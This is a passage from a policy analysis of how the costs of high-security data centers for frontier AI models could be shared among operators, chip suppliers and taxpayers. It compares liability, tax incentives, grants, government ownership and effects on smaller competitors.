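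The chance of attack in the model is also fixed, but a state chooses its targets, and it may respond to better defenses by spending more or by attacking a lab with weaker ones. If it switches labs, the careful company gains, but the public gains much less because the state still gets a frontier AI model. Covering every frontier developer therefore matters for security as well as for fairness between competitors.

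A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If a stolen model helped a rival state win a war, the damage could be many times the company's value, and even a perfect liability system could not make the owner pay for all of it. The factor of four in the example could therefore be far too low. It could also be too high if stolen models go out of date within months. No one has measured this factor, or *a*, for an AI company, so the economic model explains why there is a gap, but we can't use it to set the level of a mandate.

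### Why a rule does not settle the bill

In the example, society wants the company to spend another $100 million. That spending cuts the company's own expected loss by $50 million and everyone else's by $150 million. It is worth doing whoever pays, and the total gain is always $100 million:

| Who pays the extra $100 million | Result for the company | Result for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| The company | loses $50 million | gains $150 million |
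| Half each | breaks even | gains $100 million |
| Taxpayers | gains $50 million | gains $50 million |

The underinvestment argument therefore supports a rule that ensures the money is spent, but it isn't a reason to choose one row of this table over another. The fact that companies spend too little doesn't by itself establish whether they or the government should pay.

Who pays has some effect on the total cost. Taxes discourage work and investment, so raising $100 million costs the economy more than $100 million. Taxpayers might also pay for the first $90 million, which the company would have spent anyway. A company spending other people's money also has less reason to look for a cheaper way to do the job.

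### Four principles for dividing the cost

One reason to make the operator pay is that it creates the risk, because it chose to build something that hostile states want to steal, and it keeps the profits. An operator that bears the full cost of protecting a model will also count that cost when it decides how large a model to train and how many sites should hold a copy. If someone else paid, AI services would look cheaper than they are, and companies would build too many campuses that need guarding.

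One objection to making operators pay is that the thief creates the risk. A factory's smoke harms its neighbors directly, while a stolen model harms people only after a foreign state has broken the law to get it. This objection weakens the moral argument for charging operators more than the practical one, because nobody can make a foreign intelligence service pay, and the operator still decides how much there is to steal.

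Under the principle that whoever benefits should pay, outsiders would pay three-quarters of the cost in the example, because they receive three-quarters of the benefit. The principle suits a technology that many people rely on. Nevo cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent, and notes its growing use in defense and cybersecurity. A government that depends on a model benefits from protecting it against sabotage.

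Much of what outsiders gain from the security is protection from a danger the operator created. People who live below a dam benefit when its owner repairs it, but few of us would send them the bill. Who should pay depends on whether the public has a right to be safe from stolen models or companies have a right to build models without such protection, and a cost estimate cannot settle that question. Some of the people who benefit live in allied countries and pay no American taxes.

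One approach is to charge the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to reduce it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Operators are best placed to design halls, write code and manage staff. Chipmakers can add a protection to a chip design once, and it then covers every customer. Governments have the intelligence and legal powers to investigate staff, and only they can run air defenses.

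It is hard to decide who should pay for many defenses because they need several parties at once. Private vetting, for example, is weak without government records. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that companies may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially at SL4 and SL5. Nevo thinks a data center able to withstand the most capable states is unlikely to exist without government support. As mandates get stricter, more of the cheapest protection is the kind companies cannot provide on their own.

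Taxpayers could pay for this security because it may be a public good, such as national defense. One person can enjoy a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can be kept from enjoying it. If keeping a frontier model from a hostile state preserves a military advantage, every resident gains, including people who never use AI. Markets supply too little of such goods, and countries normally pay for them through taxes, under which people with more money usually contribute more.

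A shielded data hall is only partly a public good. It also protects one company's most valuable property and could help that company win customers who care about security. Banks likewise pay for their own vaults, even though the public benefits from a sound banking system.

Companies may also not need the help. Belfield expects complying with frontier AI rules to cost a small fraction of what development costs. He had in mind a system of notifications, risk assessments and gradually stricter security. The low estimate for the model facility, 3 percent of yearly cost, fits his description, but the middle estimate of 19 percent does not.

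The table applies each principle to the middle bill. It treats taxpayers as the representatives of everyone outside the company.

| Principle | Operator | Chip suppliers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the risk | $1.6 billion | none | none |
| Benefits, if outsiders bear three-quarters of the harm | $0.4 billion | none | $1.2 billion |
| Reduces the risk most cheaply | about $1.4 billion | about $130 million | about $40 million |
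| Public good | none | none | $1.6 billion |

In the third row, suppliers pay for developing the new chip features, and the government pays for background investigations and attack exercises. This division is less certain than it looks, because half of the cost is computing capacity lost to encryption, and only chipmakers can reduce much of that loss. A rule that charged chipmakers for part of the loss would shift several hundred million dollars a year to them and give them a reason to reduce it.

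Calabresi's principle is the most useful one for writing a rule, because it depends on facts that a regulator can investigate. It gives a good reason for operators to bear the cost of decisions they control, such as where to keep copies of the weights, but it doesn't show that they should be worse off overall. A government could keep those incentives and still compensate operators with a fixed sum that doesn't grow with their spending. Whether it should is a question of fairness, on which the dam owner and the people downstream would still disagree. The case for public money is strongest where a mandate requires more security than the company's customers or shareholders could want, such as protection against a state's top-priority operation.

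### Who pays in the end

A law can name the party that must pay for security, but that party can try to pass the cost on. If the law charges a campus owner that rents chips to an AI developer, the owner will try to raise the rent. If it charges the developer instead, the developer will offer less rent. Once contracts have adjusted, the split of the cost between them should be about the same either way.

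How tenants and owners split a new cost depends on how much each responds to price, and the less responsive side pays more. If a 1 percent rise in rent would bring in 2 percent more capacity but reduce demand by only 1 percent, tenants pay two-thirds of the cost and owners one-third. In the middle case, cash costs such as shielding, guards and delay come to about 15 cents per chip-hour, so tenants would pay about 10 cents.

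At first, owners would have to absorb most of the 15 cents, because they cannot quickly add or remove campuses and in a shortage they already charge as much as tenants will pay. They could afford to, since the rent in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is about three times the cost of ownership. Later, investors would build new campuses only if rents covered the cost of security, so tenants would end up paying most of it.

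The cost of lost computing capacity, the other 16 cents, reaches tenants faster. A developer that rents chips by the hour at an unchanged price gets 9.5 percent less work for its money. If the mandate covers every suitable campus, the developer can't avoid this loss by moving. If it covers only some of them, tenants can demand a discount or leave, and the owners of the covered sites bear the loss.

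An existing fixed-price lease leaves the cost of new security requirements with the facility's owner until the lease expires, unless the parties agreed on what happens when the law changes. If the company that owns the facility also develops the models, there is no rent to adjust, and the cost falls directly on its shareholders or customers.

Passing on the full 31 cents would raise a developer's rent by 6 percent, but its customers would face a smaller increase. If computing makes up an illustrative 60 percent of the developer's expenses, its total costs would rise by less than 4 percent. The developer would find it hard to pass on even that much if customers can switch to a model that the mandate doesn't cover.

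Chip suppliers might bear part of the bill too. When chips are the scarcest input, their price depends on how much a buyer can earn with them, so a mandate that reduces those earnings could lower the price. The model facility's computing equipment costs about $47,000 per chip. To absorb the whole middle bill, suppliers would have to cut that by roughly $11,500, or 24 percent. They have little reason to do so while buyers outside the mandate are waiting for the same chips, but would have more if the mandate covered most of the world's large buyers.

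Taxpayers would pay part of the cost even if the law charged only the companies. A profitable American company deducts its security spending from its taxable income, and the federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent. So the Treasury would lose up to about $330 million a year under the middle cost estimate, without Congress voting for a subsidy.

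## Choosing how to share the cost

Governments could split the cost of a high-security mandate in at least seven ways, from making the operator pay for everything to building the campus themselves. The choice affects both who provides the money and how well companies spend it.

### The operator pays everything

Taxpayers pay the least if the operator covers the model facility's whole bill, $1.6 billion a year in the middle estimate, because they lose only some corporate tax. The operator then has good reason to look for cheaper designs, but also for the cheapest way to pass an inspection.

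American airports ran into that problem before the attacks of September 11, 2001, when airlines paid for passenger screening. The airlines hired contractors who competed largely on price and paid screeners so little that turnover, by the GAO's count, averaged 126 percent a year at 19 large airports in 1998 and 1999. Ten weeks after the attacks, Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, the TSA. A regulator that makes operators pay for security therefore has to test how well the defenses work, because most of those airports would have passed a check of whether defenses existed.

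Electric utilities pay for security first, then recover nearly all of the money from their customers, plus a return on whatever they invested. Three days after the September 11 attacks, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity rates, assured utilities that it would let them recover prudent security spending. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company regulated this way has a reason to invest too much in physical assets, since it earns a return on a wall but not on a guard's wages.

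Guaranteed cost recovery gets utilities to spend money on security, though not always well. In April 2013, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Its owner, PG&E, announced a plan to spend $100 million on substation security, yet in August 2014 thieves cut through Metcalf's fence and stole equipment. In 2023, FERC offered utilities better terms for cybersecurity investments but excluded anything existing rules already required. An AI developer could not count on recovering its costs as utilities do, because its customers can leave for a competitor with lower costs.

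### Tax breaks for certified sites

A government could also reserve a tax break for operators that earn a security certificate. The closest model is a bill about the environmental effects of data centers, Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, introduced on July 21. It would exclude AI data centers from bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full price of equipment in the first year instead of over several. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that a site could keep the benefit by earning a green-building certificate. The local news site ARLnow reports that the certificate would have to be gold or platinum under LEED, a private rating system for buildings.

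Limiting bonus depreciation to operators with a security certificate would cost taxpayers nothing new, because Congress already gives the write-off to everyone. Operators without a certificate would pay more tax. The incentive would be fairly weak, however, because bonus depreciation only changes when a company pays its taxes. For the model facility's $27 billion of computing equipment, deducting the full cost at once instead of over the usual five-year schedule is worth about $850 million at a 21 percent tax rate and a 10 percent cost of capital, or about $200 million a year over the life of the chips.

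The low version of the mandate costs $245 million a year, and the tax break would cover most of that. It would cover only an eighth of the cost of the middle version, so an operator would give up the tax break and leave its halls unshielded. A company with no taxable profit would gain even less, since it couldn't deduct the equipment until it had profit to deduct it from.

The certificate itself is another weak point. *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?* (Newsham, Mancini and Birt, 2009) found that certified buildings used less energy on average, but 28 to 35 percent used more than comparable ordinary buildings. A security certificate based on plans and equipment could fail in the same way, and the failure would be harder to notice because energy use is metered, while the theft of a model may go undetected.

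No suitable certificate exists yet. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, wants governments to write a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against attacks by states. It expects a standard to help companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers as well as to governments. The draft that NIST released for comment in 2026 is an early step. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as carrying out the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

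The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors letting companies deduct investments immediately, opposes Warner's bill and a similar proposal from Senator Ron Wyden. It argues they would complicate the tax code, draw arbitrary lines between companies and push AI investment abroad. The last objection would matter more for a security condition, since a campus that moved abroad to avoid the condition could be easier to steal from. But $200 million a year is probably too little to make a company move a campus that costs $8.5 billion a year.

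### Higher prices for secure capacity

The government buys AI computing and could pay extra for secure capacity. Federal purchasing rules already let defense contractors charge the cost of guards, fences and military security requirements to their contracts, usually as overhead spread over all their business. If the Pentagon provides half of a factory's work, it pays for about half of the factory's guards. Official estimates put industry's spending on protecting classified information at somewhat over $1 billion a year in the 2010s.

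Those payments did not guarantee compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined several contractors' networks and found that the contractors did not consistently follow the rules for protecting sensitive data. A contractor that can bill its costs to the government also has little reason to keep them down.

If the government rented the model facility's 50-megawatt secure enclave at the roughly $5.30 per chip-hour that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, the enclave's 28,800 chips would cost about $1.3 billion a year. Paying the full $180 million cost of the enclave's security would add less than 14 percent. If the operator instead shielded the whole campus and the government still rented 5 percent of it, the overhead method would charge the government about $80 million of the middle bill, leaving the operator to recover $1.5 billion elsewhere.

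This method rewards companies for securing only what the government buys, so a thief could still steal the same model from any ordinary data hall that ran it. The government is also a small customer in this market. In his SL5 proposal for IFP, Nevo cites a value of $4.6 billion for AI-related federal contracts in August 2023, after a rise of almost 1,200 percent in a year. That was about half the yearly cost of one model facility, though the total has surely grown since.

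### Public research and shared designs

Research is a natural candidate for public funding because every operator can use the results. IAPS recommends funding work on three neglected problems: AI chips that leak secrets through radio and power signals, tampering in the supply chain, and the theft of model weights. It suggests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hire two program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. Small-business grants and prizes could supplement their programs.

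Nevo's longer list includes having DARPA develop tools that replace insecure parts of existing software without breaking it, and having the NSA teach AI companies its methods for auditing code. He also wants the government to release some of its tamper-resistance technology, which it has partly kept to itself. He wants new hardware developed at least until it works in realistic conditions, because chipmakers seldom adopt laboratory results directly.

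Some of this work has begun. DARPA (2026) describes a program called AI Forge that funds basic research on secure and reliable AI. The research is chosen to complement what companies already do and to reduce the risk for those that develop it further. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, calls for more research on infrastructure security and wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure.

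Cutting the slowdown in encrypted training from 15 percent to 4 percent would save ten campuses like the model facility $4.7 billion a year. A hypothetical $1 billion program with a one-in-four chance of achieving that would be expected to repay its cost within a year. But Nvidia and its customers already have reason to pursue savings that large, so some public money would replace private money. Public money would achieve more if spent on features with few commercial buyers, such as protection against radio leaks.

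Shared designs spread the cost in a similar way. If five developers each spent $200 million adapting their software to confidential computing, they would spend $1 billion on largely the same work. Any company could build on RAND's published design for a secure inference site, although nobody has yet built it. However, an attacker who finds a flaw in a shared design can use it at every site built that way.

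Research alone doesn't oblige anyone to use its results. A company that would lose 10 percent of its computing capacity to a new protection may leave it switched off even if the design is free. Public research therefore works best alongside a mandate, because it lowers the cost of complying.

### Land and permits in return for security

IFP's proposed Special Compute Zones would give companies faster permits and help with power plants in return for strong security. IFP reasons that quick access to energy is the most valuable thing the United States can offer an AI company, so offering it can make strong security make commercial sense.

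The bargain makes financial sense for the company as long as computing is scarce. Paying the middle bill over the life of the buildings is equivalent to paying about $12 billion upfront. At the rent in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, the model facility would earn roughly $1.5 billion a month more than it costs to own and run, so opening eight months sooner would cover the whole bill. If rents fell close to cost, those eight months would be worth very little, and the bargain would leave the company worse off.

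The cost to the public depends on how the government helps. Approving a permit faster costs little. A cheap loan exposes taxpayers to losses if the project fails. IFP also proposes using the Defense Production Act to move transformers and turbines for these campuses to the front of the queue. The act lets the president require suppliers to fill defense orders first, so other buyers, including ordinary utilities, would wait longer.

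IFP cites several precedents for attaching security conditions to federal help. A 2009 grant program for modernizing the power grid required every recipient to write a cybersecurity plan. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidized semiconductor factories, recipients had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and the Commerce Department can take money back from companies that break the terms. A permit gives the government less leverage than a subsidy, because the government cannot easily withdraw a power line once the campus depends on it.

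The zones could also provide too little security. IFP lists existing standards that companies should meet, such as the top tier of the Pentagon's certification for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified data. It concedes that meeting these standards would not fully protect a campus against the most sophisticated attackers. To fill the gap, it proposes direct government help, including contacts in the intelligence agencies, background screening, simulated attacks and tracking equipment shipments. Taxpayers would pay for those services, and the agencies would need staff to provide them.

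Congress has since weakened this bargaining position. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which limits the length of environmental reviews and the lawsuits that can delay energy projects (Geman 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum 2026) calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to new AI sites. These descriptions of the law mention no security requirements for data centers. Developers will therefore get some of the speed that IFP wanted to trade for security without promising anything in return, although the government can still offer them federal land, loans and priority for equipment.

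### Grants and credits

A grant or tax credit pays part of the cost directly. The Port Security Grant Program, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs, has helped American ports buy cameras, patrol boats and barriers since the early 2000s. Public bodies generally pay 25 percent of a project's cost, and private companies pay 50 percent. Having to pay a share discourages ports from asking for things they don't want.

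The GAO reported in 2011 that FEMA had no good measure of whether its grants to ports made them safer, and that ports had drawn only about a quarter of the money awarded over the previous five fiscal years. Slow spending would be a serious problem for AI campuses, which take about two years to build.

The sums would also be much larger. In the middle case, the model facility has about $3.4 billion of one-time security costs, not counting delay. Paying half of that would cost $1.7 billion for a single campus, about 17 times the port program's typical annual funding of $100 million. A grant limited to construction would also favor walls over guards, as utility rates do, even if guards would do more good.

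### A worked split

The simplest fair rule would have the operator pay for the security it would have bought anyway and the government share the cost of the rest. Suppose the operator of the model facility would have spent an illustrative $200 million a year on security without a mandate, and the government pays half of the extra building, chip and staff costs.

| Yearly cost in the middle case | Operator | Government |
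|---|---|---|
| Security the operator would have bought anyway, $200 million | $200 million | none |
| Extra building, chip and staff costs, $720 million | $360 million | $360 million |
| Lost computing capacity and delay, $865 million | $865 million | none |
| **Total, about $1.8 billion** | **about $1.4 billion** | **$360 million** |

A 50 percent share covers only 23 percent of the added cost, because the government pays nothing toward lost capacity or delay. There is good reason to exclude these items. No invoice records the capacity lost to a slower chip, so the government would have to rely on the operator's own estimate. The operator would also have less reason to tune its software. Including both items would raise the government's payment to about $790 million a year.

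The weak point is that outsiders cannot check the $200 million. The operator gains 50 cents for every dollar it moves from the first row to the second, so if it described $100 million of its ordinary spending as a response to the mandate, it would collect another $50 million a year without making the campus any safer.

An operator could relabel ordinary costs as security costs without outright fraud. It could bill the guards it already employs as a new response force, or describe backup generators, which every data center needs, as protection against sabotage. It could charge the government for encrypted computing that its business customers had already asked for, or count half the salaries of engineers who spend a few hours a week on security as a security cost. Much of this would be a matter of opinion, so it would be hard to punish.

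An operator could also delay its security purchases to qualify for a subsidy. If Congress spent a year debating one, companies would have a reason to wait for the money, which would make campuses less safe in the meantime. A law could prevent this by covering eligible purchases made before it passed, though the subsidy would then pay for some that companies had already decided to make.

Self-reported baselines can be far too low. When Congress created the TSA, it charged airlines a fee based on what they had spent on screening in 2000, so an airline that reported lower costs owed less. The airlines reported a total of about $319 million, almost 30 percent less than the $448 million the GAO later estimated they had spent. Those reports covered money already spent. A company could much more easily understate a forecast of what it *would have* spent without a mandate.

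A fixed payment would let the government share the cost of radio shielding without checking the operator's accounts. At official prices, shielding adds $390 per square foot to a secure hall. The government could pay half of that, $195, for every square foot that passes a shielding test. For the model facility's 1.5 million square feet, this would be a one-time cost of about $290 million. An inspector would only need to measure the floor and test the walls, and an operator that found a cheaper way to shield would keep the savings.

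Fixed payments work best for security measures that few companies buy on their own, such as shielding and deep background vetting. They are unsuitable for ordinary guards, access badges and firewalls, because nearly every operator already has these and would mostly be paid for nothing new. Fixed payments also overpay operators with low costs and may not persuade those with high costs to adopt the measures.

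### Government-owned campuses

Nevo's plan for reaching SL5 ends with the government owning the buildings. It has three stages:

1. Federal agencies study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, including whether they could convert existing government or commercial sites.
2. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy funds small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train large new ones from scratch.
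3. The government and private partners build full-scale SL5 campuses, which Nevo expects to need tens of billions of dollars. The government owns them, and partners run them much as contractors run the national laboratories.

The first two stages are fairly cheap and would replace many of the guesses in any cost estimate with real prices. A 50-megawatt pilot would cost about $600 million a year to own, run and secure, based on the model facility's costs. Nevo also sees the pilots as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous or strategically important after training. Shielding ten campuses would cost almost $16 billion a year, far more than one shelter shared by several companies. A shelter would help only if a company moved its model there before a thief reached it.

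A full campus like the model facility would cost about $44 billion to build, including security, but taxpayers might get much of that back. If the government charged tenants what the same computing would cost at an ordinary campus, taxpayers would cover only the $1.6 billion difference each year. At recent market rents, the government would make a large profit. It would also carry the risk that demand for computing collapses, leaving it with $27 billion of chips that lose value every month.

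A government agency that owned the facilities would probably approve new software more slowly than a company would, because it would be blamed publicly for a security failure and would gain little from a faster training run. The public may want that caution for the most dangerous models. But an AI developer that had a choice might keep its best models elsewhere, and the government's facility would then not protect the models it was built for.

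Government ownership doesn't guarantee security either. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building that stores its enriched uranium. The government owned the plant, and contractors ran and guarded it. The Energy Department's inspector general described "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response. IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. A government-owned campus would still need outside testing.

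### Political resistance to subsidy

Any public payment to AI companies will meet strong opposition. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centers and grid equipment. The next month its finance chief suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure, but soon withdrew the word. Critics objected to asking taxpayers to support investments whose profits would go to private owners. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading company failed, others would take its place.

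Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He thought it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, as long as they also received the profits. That idea is close to the last stage of Nevo's plan.

The size of OpenAI's request helps explain the reaction. A 35 percent credit on the whole model facility would cost up to $14 billion, most of it for chips and buildings that companies were already rushing to buy. The same credit on only the facility's one-time security costs would come to about $1.2 billion. Critics mainly object that the public would pay for private investment that was happening anyway. That objection is much weaker for shielding than for servers, but it becomes stronger again if operators can relabel ordinary spending as security.

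Congress has been moving toward charging data centers more. On September 16, 2026, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to make data centers, rather than other electricity customers, pay for the grid upgrades they need. But the bill would only require states to consider such a standard, not adopt it, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The article also reports a University of Massachusetts poll in which 65 percent of respondents opposed an AI data center in their community.

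That bill has not become law. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026) reports that a Democrat's objection stopped it in the Senate. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said it did nothing meaningful about rising costs. Jones's *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (2026) reports that the Senate failed to advance the bill on September 30. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

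A stronger provision passed instead in BAAJA, the new permitting law, which requires data centers that meet its definition to pay all the transmission costs regulators assign to them and gives FERC 90 days to propose rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). Heinrich's office estimated that data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under earlier policy (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026).

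The fight over who must pay resumed on the day of the signing, when the Senate passed a follow-up bill exempting data centers that mainly provide internet access or communications services. Earthjustice, an environmental group that opposed BAAJA, warned that the exemption might cover all cloud services and even chatbots (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*). The House is likely to vote around December 8. A security subsidy would attract the same kind of lobbying over definitions.

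Grid costs differ from security costs because a new power line mainly serves the data center, while better protection for a model also helps outsiders. Voters may not see much difference, though. Under the split worked out above, ten campuses would receive $3.6 billion a year, or $36 billion over a decade, which is almost exactly the extra amount BAAJA is supposed to collect from data centers.

One way around this is to raise the public share from the industry, as the TSA does from travelers. Passengers pay a security fee of $5.60 for each one-way trip, which has recently raised a little over $4 billion a year toward the roughly $11 billion the TSA spends. A similar levy on all large AI data centers could pay for security at the few that train frontier models. If it covered twice as many chips as the ten campuses have, it could raise $3.6 billion by charging less than 4 cents per chip-hour.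 The law would have to reserve the money for security. Since a 2013 budget deal, Congress has used more than $1 billion a year of the passenger fee to reduce the federal deficit.

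## Judging whether the mandate favors the largest companies

One objection to a high-security mandate is that it would help hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google at the expense of smaller companies, and public funding would not fully answer it. Some security costs barely depend on the size of a site. A company has to design secure software, set up a vetting system and win accreditation whether it runs 50,000 chips or 500,000. If these fixed costs came to $500 million, they would add 1.25 percent to the price of a $40 billion campus and 12.5 percent to the price of a $4 billion one.

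### How much of the bill is fixed

Most of the cost in the middle estimate for the model facility rises with the size of the site. A campus a tenth of the size would lose a tenth as much computing capacity to encryption and need about a tenth as much shielding. Roughly $175 million of the $1.6 billion a year would stay the same, because it covers software and encryptors, the staff who maintain the air gap, the added guards and security specialists, and the audits and attack exercises.

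| Middle case, per year | $40 billion campus | $4 billion campus |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $175 million | $175 million |
| Costs that grow with the site | $1.4 billion | $140 million |
| **Total** | **about $1.6 billion** | **about $315 million** |
| Share of the site's yearly cost | 19% | 37% |
| Per chip-hour | 31 cents | 62 cents |

The mandate would cost the small campus twice as much per chip, but size helps little above a gigawatt. A hyperscaler that could spread every fixed cost over ten one-gigawatt campuses would save only another 3 cents per chip-hour. On cost alone, a young company with one very large campus could compete with Amazon on nearly equal terms, but an older company with several small sites would be at a disadvantage.

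A weaker mandate would cost less but favor the largest companies more. In the low case, about half of the $245 million a year is fixed, so the mandate would add 3 percent to the large campus's yearly cost and 16 percent to the small one's. Rules that mainly require plans, specialists and audits burden small sites the most.

### Advantages other than size

The largest cloud companies also already have experience with classified computing, cleared staff and accredited designs. Amazon won a $600 million contract in 2013 to run a cloud for the CIA, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle later built classified clouds of their own.

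Security conditions have limited competition for a cloud contract before. In 2018 the Pentagon planned to give one company a ten-year contract, called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion. Bidders needed at least three American data centers, 150 miles or more apart, that already had a federal security authorization. Oracle could not meet that condition in time, sued, and lost. Google withdrew partly because it lacked some certifications. Only Amazon and Microsoft reached the final round.

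The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 and in 2022 divided a replacement contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Oracle, both rich companies, had therefore qualified within about four years, but no smaller cloud provider won a share.

Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, so they could themselves add the protections that the SL5 draft calls for. A smaller cloud provider would have to wait for Nvidia or another supplier to do it.

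### Who has asked for licenses

Critics are suspicious partly because some large companies have asked for licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the Senate to require licenses for developers of the most capable models. The following week Microsoft endorsed the idea in *Governing AI*, its blueprint for regulation, and proposed licensing the data centers too. To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and perhaps comply with export controls.

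Microsoft expected developers to have a choice of several licensed operators, and said developers could also license their own sites. It offered its expertise to help governments decide which models to cover and what license holders must do. That help would be useful, because few people outside the largest companies know how to run such sites. But a standard based mainly on those companies' advice could end up describing the way they already build.

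Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, compared a license to train models with a license to write code and warned that it would concentrate power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would be hard to enforce and would make the industry more concentrated. Andrew Ng, a founder of the AI research team Google Brain, later accused large companies of promoting fears of human extinction to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors.

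The large companies disagreed, however. IBM opposed licensing, and Google preferred to rely on existing regulators. A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs, so its motive is weak evidence of whether the rule is good.

Altman's position had changed by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released AI models would be disastrous. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI startups, wants lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, and argues that small companies cannot afford the compliance staff that large ones have.

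Smaller clouds do not all have the same interests. CoreWeave, one of the largest companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, created a business in October 2025 to serve federal agencies. A strict certificate might help a company like CoreWeave compete against still smaller ones.

Advocates of open models worry mainly about what the mandate would cover. A duty to guard the weights of every model above some threshold would in effect ban publishing those weights. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that because hostile states could steal closed models anyway, a world of closed models would leave the best ones to a few big companies and those states, while startups and universities went without. A year later he said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

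### Cybersecurity rules for defense contractors

The closest comparison is the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) gives separate cost estimates for small and larger companies.

| Official estimate per company | Small | Larger |
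|---|---|---|
| Level 1: yearly self-assessment | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2: outside certification, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3: new equipment and software, one time | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3: upkeep, per year | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

An audit costs nearly the same whatever the size of the company. At Level 1, small companies pay more, because the Pentagon assumed they would hire outside help at $260 an hour while larger ones used their own staff. The engineering for Level 3 costs a small company about an eighth of what it costs a larger one. These are forecasts based on assumed hours and prices, but they support the split in the model facility's bill. An AI mandate whose main costs were slower chips and shielded walls would be more like the Level 3 engineering than like an audit.

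The estimates for Levels 1 and 2 leave out the cost of the protections themselves because earlier rules already required them. SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses, estimates that Level 2 certification can cost a small company up to $593,800 in total. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* attributes most of the difference between the estimates to weaknesses that contractors should have fixed years ago. Contractors handling this kind of information have had to meet the underlying standards since 2017, but for years the government mostly relied on their own claims of compliance. Requiring certification would have forced companies that had not complied to pay for all the missing protections at once.

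According to GAO, the Pentagon found that the rule would have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small companies, and estimated its total cost at about $4 billion a year. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the phase that would have made outside audits common, four months before it was due to start. It said its review would aim to lower barriers for small and medium-sized businesses.

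Over half of the more than 1,100 responses supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The effect on participation is less clear. SBA says that the rules caused many firms to leave defense work or consider leaving, but gives no count. Summit 7, a company that works with defense contractors on compliance, counts 1,113 Level 2 certifications by the end of March 2026 in *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC*, and calls that years ahead of the Pentagon's forecast. That total does not separate small companies from large ones. Because the Pentagon stopped before the audits became widespread, nobody can observe how many small suppliers would have left.

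The shortage of auditors may have been as serious as the cost. CSIS reports that by late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. SBA says more than 120,000 small businesses would have had to seek compliance. An AI mandate would cover far fewer sites but need inspectors who are much harder to find. A company with ten campuses could keep earning money at nine of them while one waited for inspection, but a company with a single new campus would earn nothing during the wait.

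### Federal approval for cloud services

Companies generally need FedRAMP authorization to sell cloud services to federal agencies. For *Cloud Security*, GAO asked 13 providers what authorization had cost them between 2020 and 2022, and eight gave estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. One small business reported $3 million, which included rebuilding some of its systems. Another provider reported $367,000 but counted only the fee for its outside assessor. Because the companies counted different things, the figures don't show whether small providers paid more than large ones, but they do show that a small provider's costs can be close to the highest reported.

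Providers also needed a federal agency to sponsor them. Four providers, including two small businesses, told GAO that sponsors were hard to find because agencies wanted the service but didn't want to bear the cost of reviewing it. A hyperscaler that already serves dozens of agencies is less likely to have that problem.

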